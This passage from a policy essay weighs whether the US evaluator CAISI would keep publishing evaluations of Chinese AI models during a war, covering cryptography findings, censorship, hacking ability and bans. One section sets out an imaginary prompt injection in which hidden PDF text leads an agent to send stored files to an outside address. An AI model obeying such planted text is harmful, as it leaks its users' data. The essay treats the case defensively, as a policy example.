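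A closer parallel to the fission papers appeared in 2026, also in peacetime. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that internet traffic relies on. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. The government asked them to pause, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

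Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reported that all three companies had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography at AI companies and a right to see important results first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when".

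In a more guarded joint reply, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were consulting the government on what to disclose. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same objection, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

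In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The later findings did, which probably explains the secrecy better than any general turn against publication. By the same reasoning, a benchmark score for a PRC model would be more likely to be published than a working attack on agents that companies and armies already use.

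Even then, on December 2, the NSA publicly urged organizations responsible for national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the agency did not specify which systems were affected or what the discoveries were. But the advice itself was a clue, because an opponent can usually learn roughly where to look from a warning that lets people protect themselves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these two older methods.

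### Performance gaps and censorship in wartime

Companies can use CAISI's performance scores to choose a model in peacetime, but few American companies would adopt new Chinese software during a war. The scores would then mainly interest military planners, Congress and allies, who would want to know how well Chinese models handle tasks such as planning supply routes. CAISI's public reports have not covered such tasks.

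China would learn little from a public score for its own model, because its developers can run the same test. It could learn more from the scores of American models, such as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in the GLM-5.2 report. A wartime government would probably withhold those scores, much as Weinberger removed American forces from the comparisons in 1983. It would also be tempted to publish a large American lead and suppress a small one. A wartime estimate of the gap would therefore deserve less trust than the peacetime estimate of eight months, which was already uncertain.

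Results from censorship tests would be more valuable in a war. People would ask chatbots who fired first, how many had died and whether Taiwan had surrendered, and a Chinese model might repeat Beijing's version. Warnings about this would matter most to users in neutral countries and to Americans who did not know that a product was built on a Chinese model. Most models would lack information about recent events unless they could search the web, so testers would have to check which sources a model chose as well as what it had learned in training.

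Chinese officials require the censorship that CAISI measures, so they would learn almost nothing from these results. That makes censorship the safest subject to keep publishing on. It is also the easiest to misuse, because the US government would be deciding which accounts of the war counted as false while being one side in it. Reports written with a neutral country's institute, or limited to facts that independent observers had confirmed, would be more believable. CAISI has released no censorship results since those for Kimi K2 Thinking, so it would have to start publishing them again.

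### Dangerous abilities in wartime

Hospitals, power companies and banks would need to know how Chinese models could be used against their networks, whether or not they used the models themselves. Chinese military hackers and criminals exploiting wartime confusion could both use these models. The attacks on South Korean banks in 2026 had already involved DeepSeek and Z.ai models.

China would know its own models' abilities at least as well as CAISI did, but it could still learn from published evaluations what American testers had missed. If CAISI reported that a model completed half of a simulated attack, and Chinese hackers had used the same model to complete all of it, they would know American defenders were underestimating them. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing what defenders should do and leaving out information that reveals the limits of the government's knowledge.

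Ukraine's experience is a reason to keep publishing during a war. Power companies learned from its malware warnings what to look for while the attacks were happening. To be equally useful, CAISI's reports would have to list the individual flaws a model can exploit, as the Japanese institute's proposal would require. CAISI could also send such a list privately to large utilities, but it could not reach every small clinic that way.

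Biology is different because few members of the public could act on the details. CAISI already keeps its biology questions private. In a war, it would have good reason to withhold the compliance rates too if it thought publishing them might lead someone to a particular model.

### A hijacking flaw in a model both sides use

War would most change the value of publishing weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Suppose 2,000 American companies use a Chinese model to process documents, and a Chinese army supply office uses the same model to sort shipping requests. CAISI then discovers that a line of hidden text in a PDF makes an agent running the model send its stored files to an outside address in 70% of attempts. This example is imaginary, but the House committees found that a Chinese military cyber training facility had asked for DeepSeek.

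The companies could protect themselves by requiring a person to approve outgoing files, but the supply office could read the same report and do the same. If the flaw stayed secret, American intelligence could try to use it. It would also need to get a document to the office's agent and get the files out of a military network. If the chances of doing these are 50% and 20%, the whole operation has a 7% chance of success (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2).

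Secrecy also has a cost. Criminals or Chinese hackers can study the same weights and may find the flaw themselves. Suppose the chance of this is 60%, and a public warning would have prevented half the damage they did to American companies. Keeping the secret then costs 30% of that damage on average. If V is the value of the intelligence and D is the damage from an attack without a warning, secrecy is worthwhile only when

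0.07 × V > 0.30 × D, or V > 4.3 × D.

If there is a 60% chance that someone else finds and uses the flaw, the intelligence would have to be worth more than four times the damage. An army's shipping requests would rarely be worth that much in peacetime, but in a war they might reveal where missiles were going. War would also make attacks on American companies more likely, and if the chance that someone else finds and uses the flaw rose to 90%, the intelligence would have to be worth 6.4 times the damage. War could therefore strengthen the case for warning companies as well as the case for spying.

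The case for publishing also depends on how many Americans use the model. If 90% of the companies had already stopped using it and the potential damage fell in proportion, the intelligence would need to be worth only about 0.43 times the original damage at the 60% chance. So a successful campaign against using Chinese models would weaken the main reason for publishing their flaws.

All these probabilities are invented, and officials cannot easily compare military intelligence with a company's losses. The calculation also assumes that the Chinese office reads the warning and acts on it, and that nobody uses the warning to build an attack. The office might have modified its copy of the model, in which case the flaw might not work there.

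Officials would have options between publishing everything and saying nothing. During the Second World War, the US War Department described captured German and Japanese weapons to its own troops in bulletins marked "Restricted", then the lowest grade of secrecy. CAISI could similarly notify the 2,000 companies privately, but with so many recipients, the notice would probably leak. It could also publish general advice on limiting outgoing files without naming the model. Or intelligence agencies could use the flaw for a few weeks and then let CAISI publish it. In a war, officials would most likely publish general advice at once and details later, which would leave some companies unaware that they were especially exposed.

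### Closed weights, a ban or a transfer to the NSA

CAISI's reports could also end, without any decision to keep them secret, if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing the model weights CAISI depends on. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government certainly has this power but has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for AI to be secure and controllable.

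Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban on open releases, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely and the strongest models need very expensive hardware. Webster thinks a hacking threat to China's own interests is a more plausible reason. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy and is quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), likewise thinks Beijing may come to see models with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos as too dangerous to release. In July, Uren noted reports that Beijing was considering export controls on open-weight models, and predicted that the period of frequent, highly capable releases was ending.

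Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about a month after the attacks on South Korean banks became public, so an attack abroad with Chinese models was evidently not enough to make Beijing stop such releases. A war would give it stronger reasons to do so. The US military could download a Chinese model as easily as anyone else, and Beijing might want to keep its best hacking models for its own forces.

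If Chinese companies stopped releasing their weights, CAISI could keep testing the copies it already had, but these would soon be out of date. To test newer models, it would have to use the companies' servers, and the companies would probably refuse American government customers in a war. Testing through disguised accounts would be an intelligence operation, and its results would normally be classified because publishing them could expose the accounts.

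An American ban on Chinese models would have a slower effect. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one embedded model could take six months, so companies would need security warnings most in the months after a ban. But a ban would not reduce the need for reports on hacking ability, since attackers would ignore it, and companies in allied countries might still use the models.

The government could also move the testing to defense agencies. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models for weaknesses. That seems too strong, since CAISI has found serious flaws in American products, but the NSA is much larger and has far more experience with secret work.

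Transferring the evaluations to the NSA would not end publication entirely. The NSA signed the September advisory on distillation and issued the December warning on cryptography. But neither document included the scores, test conditions and error margins that let outsiders check CAISI's work. The NSA would probably publish instructions without the evidence behind them.

### The case for continuing and the case for stopping

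One argument for continuing to publish is that millions of Americans depend on hospitals, banks and power companies whose staff have no security clearances and so could not read classified evaluations. These organizations would be more likely to be attacked in a war than in peacetime. Another argument is that Chinese developers would already know most of what was in a report, so secrecy would mainly keep the information from Americans and their allies. Ukraine faced a similar choice while under attack and kept publishing warnings.

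The strongest argument for stopping publication is that the public might lose little, because security companies such as Irregular and institutes in Britain and Japan can test the same downloaded models. If CAISI's scores are safe to publish because others can produce them, others can also issue the warnings. The results that only CAISI could produce, such as those from tests built with intelligence agencies, would be the ones most worth keeping secret. An official would also take a greater personal risk by approving a report that helped the enemy than by delaying one that might have helped a hospital.

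This argument assumes that the other testers would keep publishing. Britain and Japan might be in the war too, and the NSA could ask American companies to withhold results, as it reportedly did with cryptography. Many organizations would trust a government warning more than one from a company that sells security services. The argument is convincing for new attacks and for restricted American models' test scores, but not for warnings about what Chinese models can do to American networks.

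In a long war, CAISI would probably stop publishing detailed comparisons of Chinese and American models. Warnings about attacks and findings on Chinese propaganda would probably continue, although CISA or the NSA might issue them instead. The fission papers and the cryptography request suggest that the change could begin before any fighting. An early sign would be a CAISI report that described a Chinese model in detail but left out the scores of American models.
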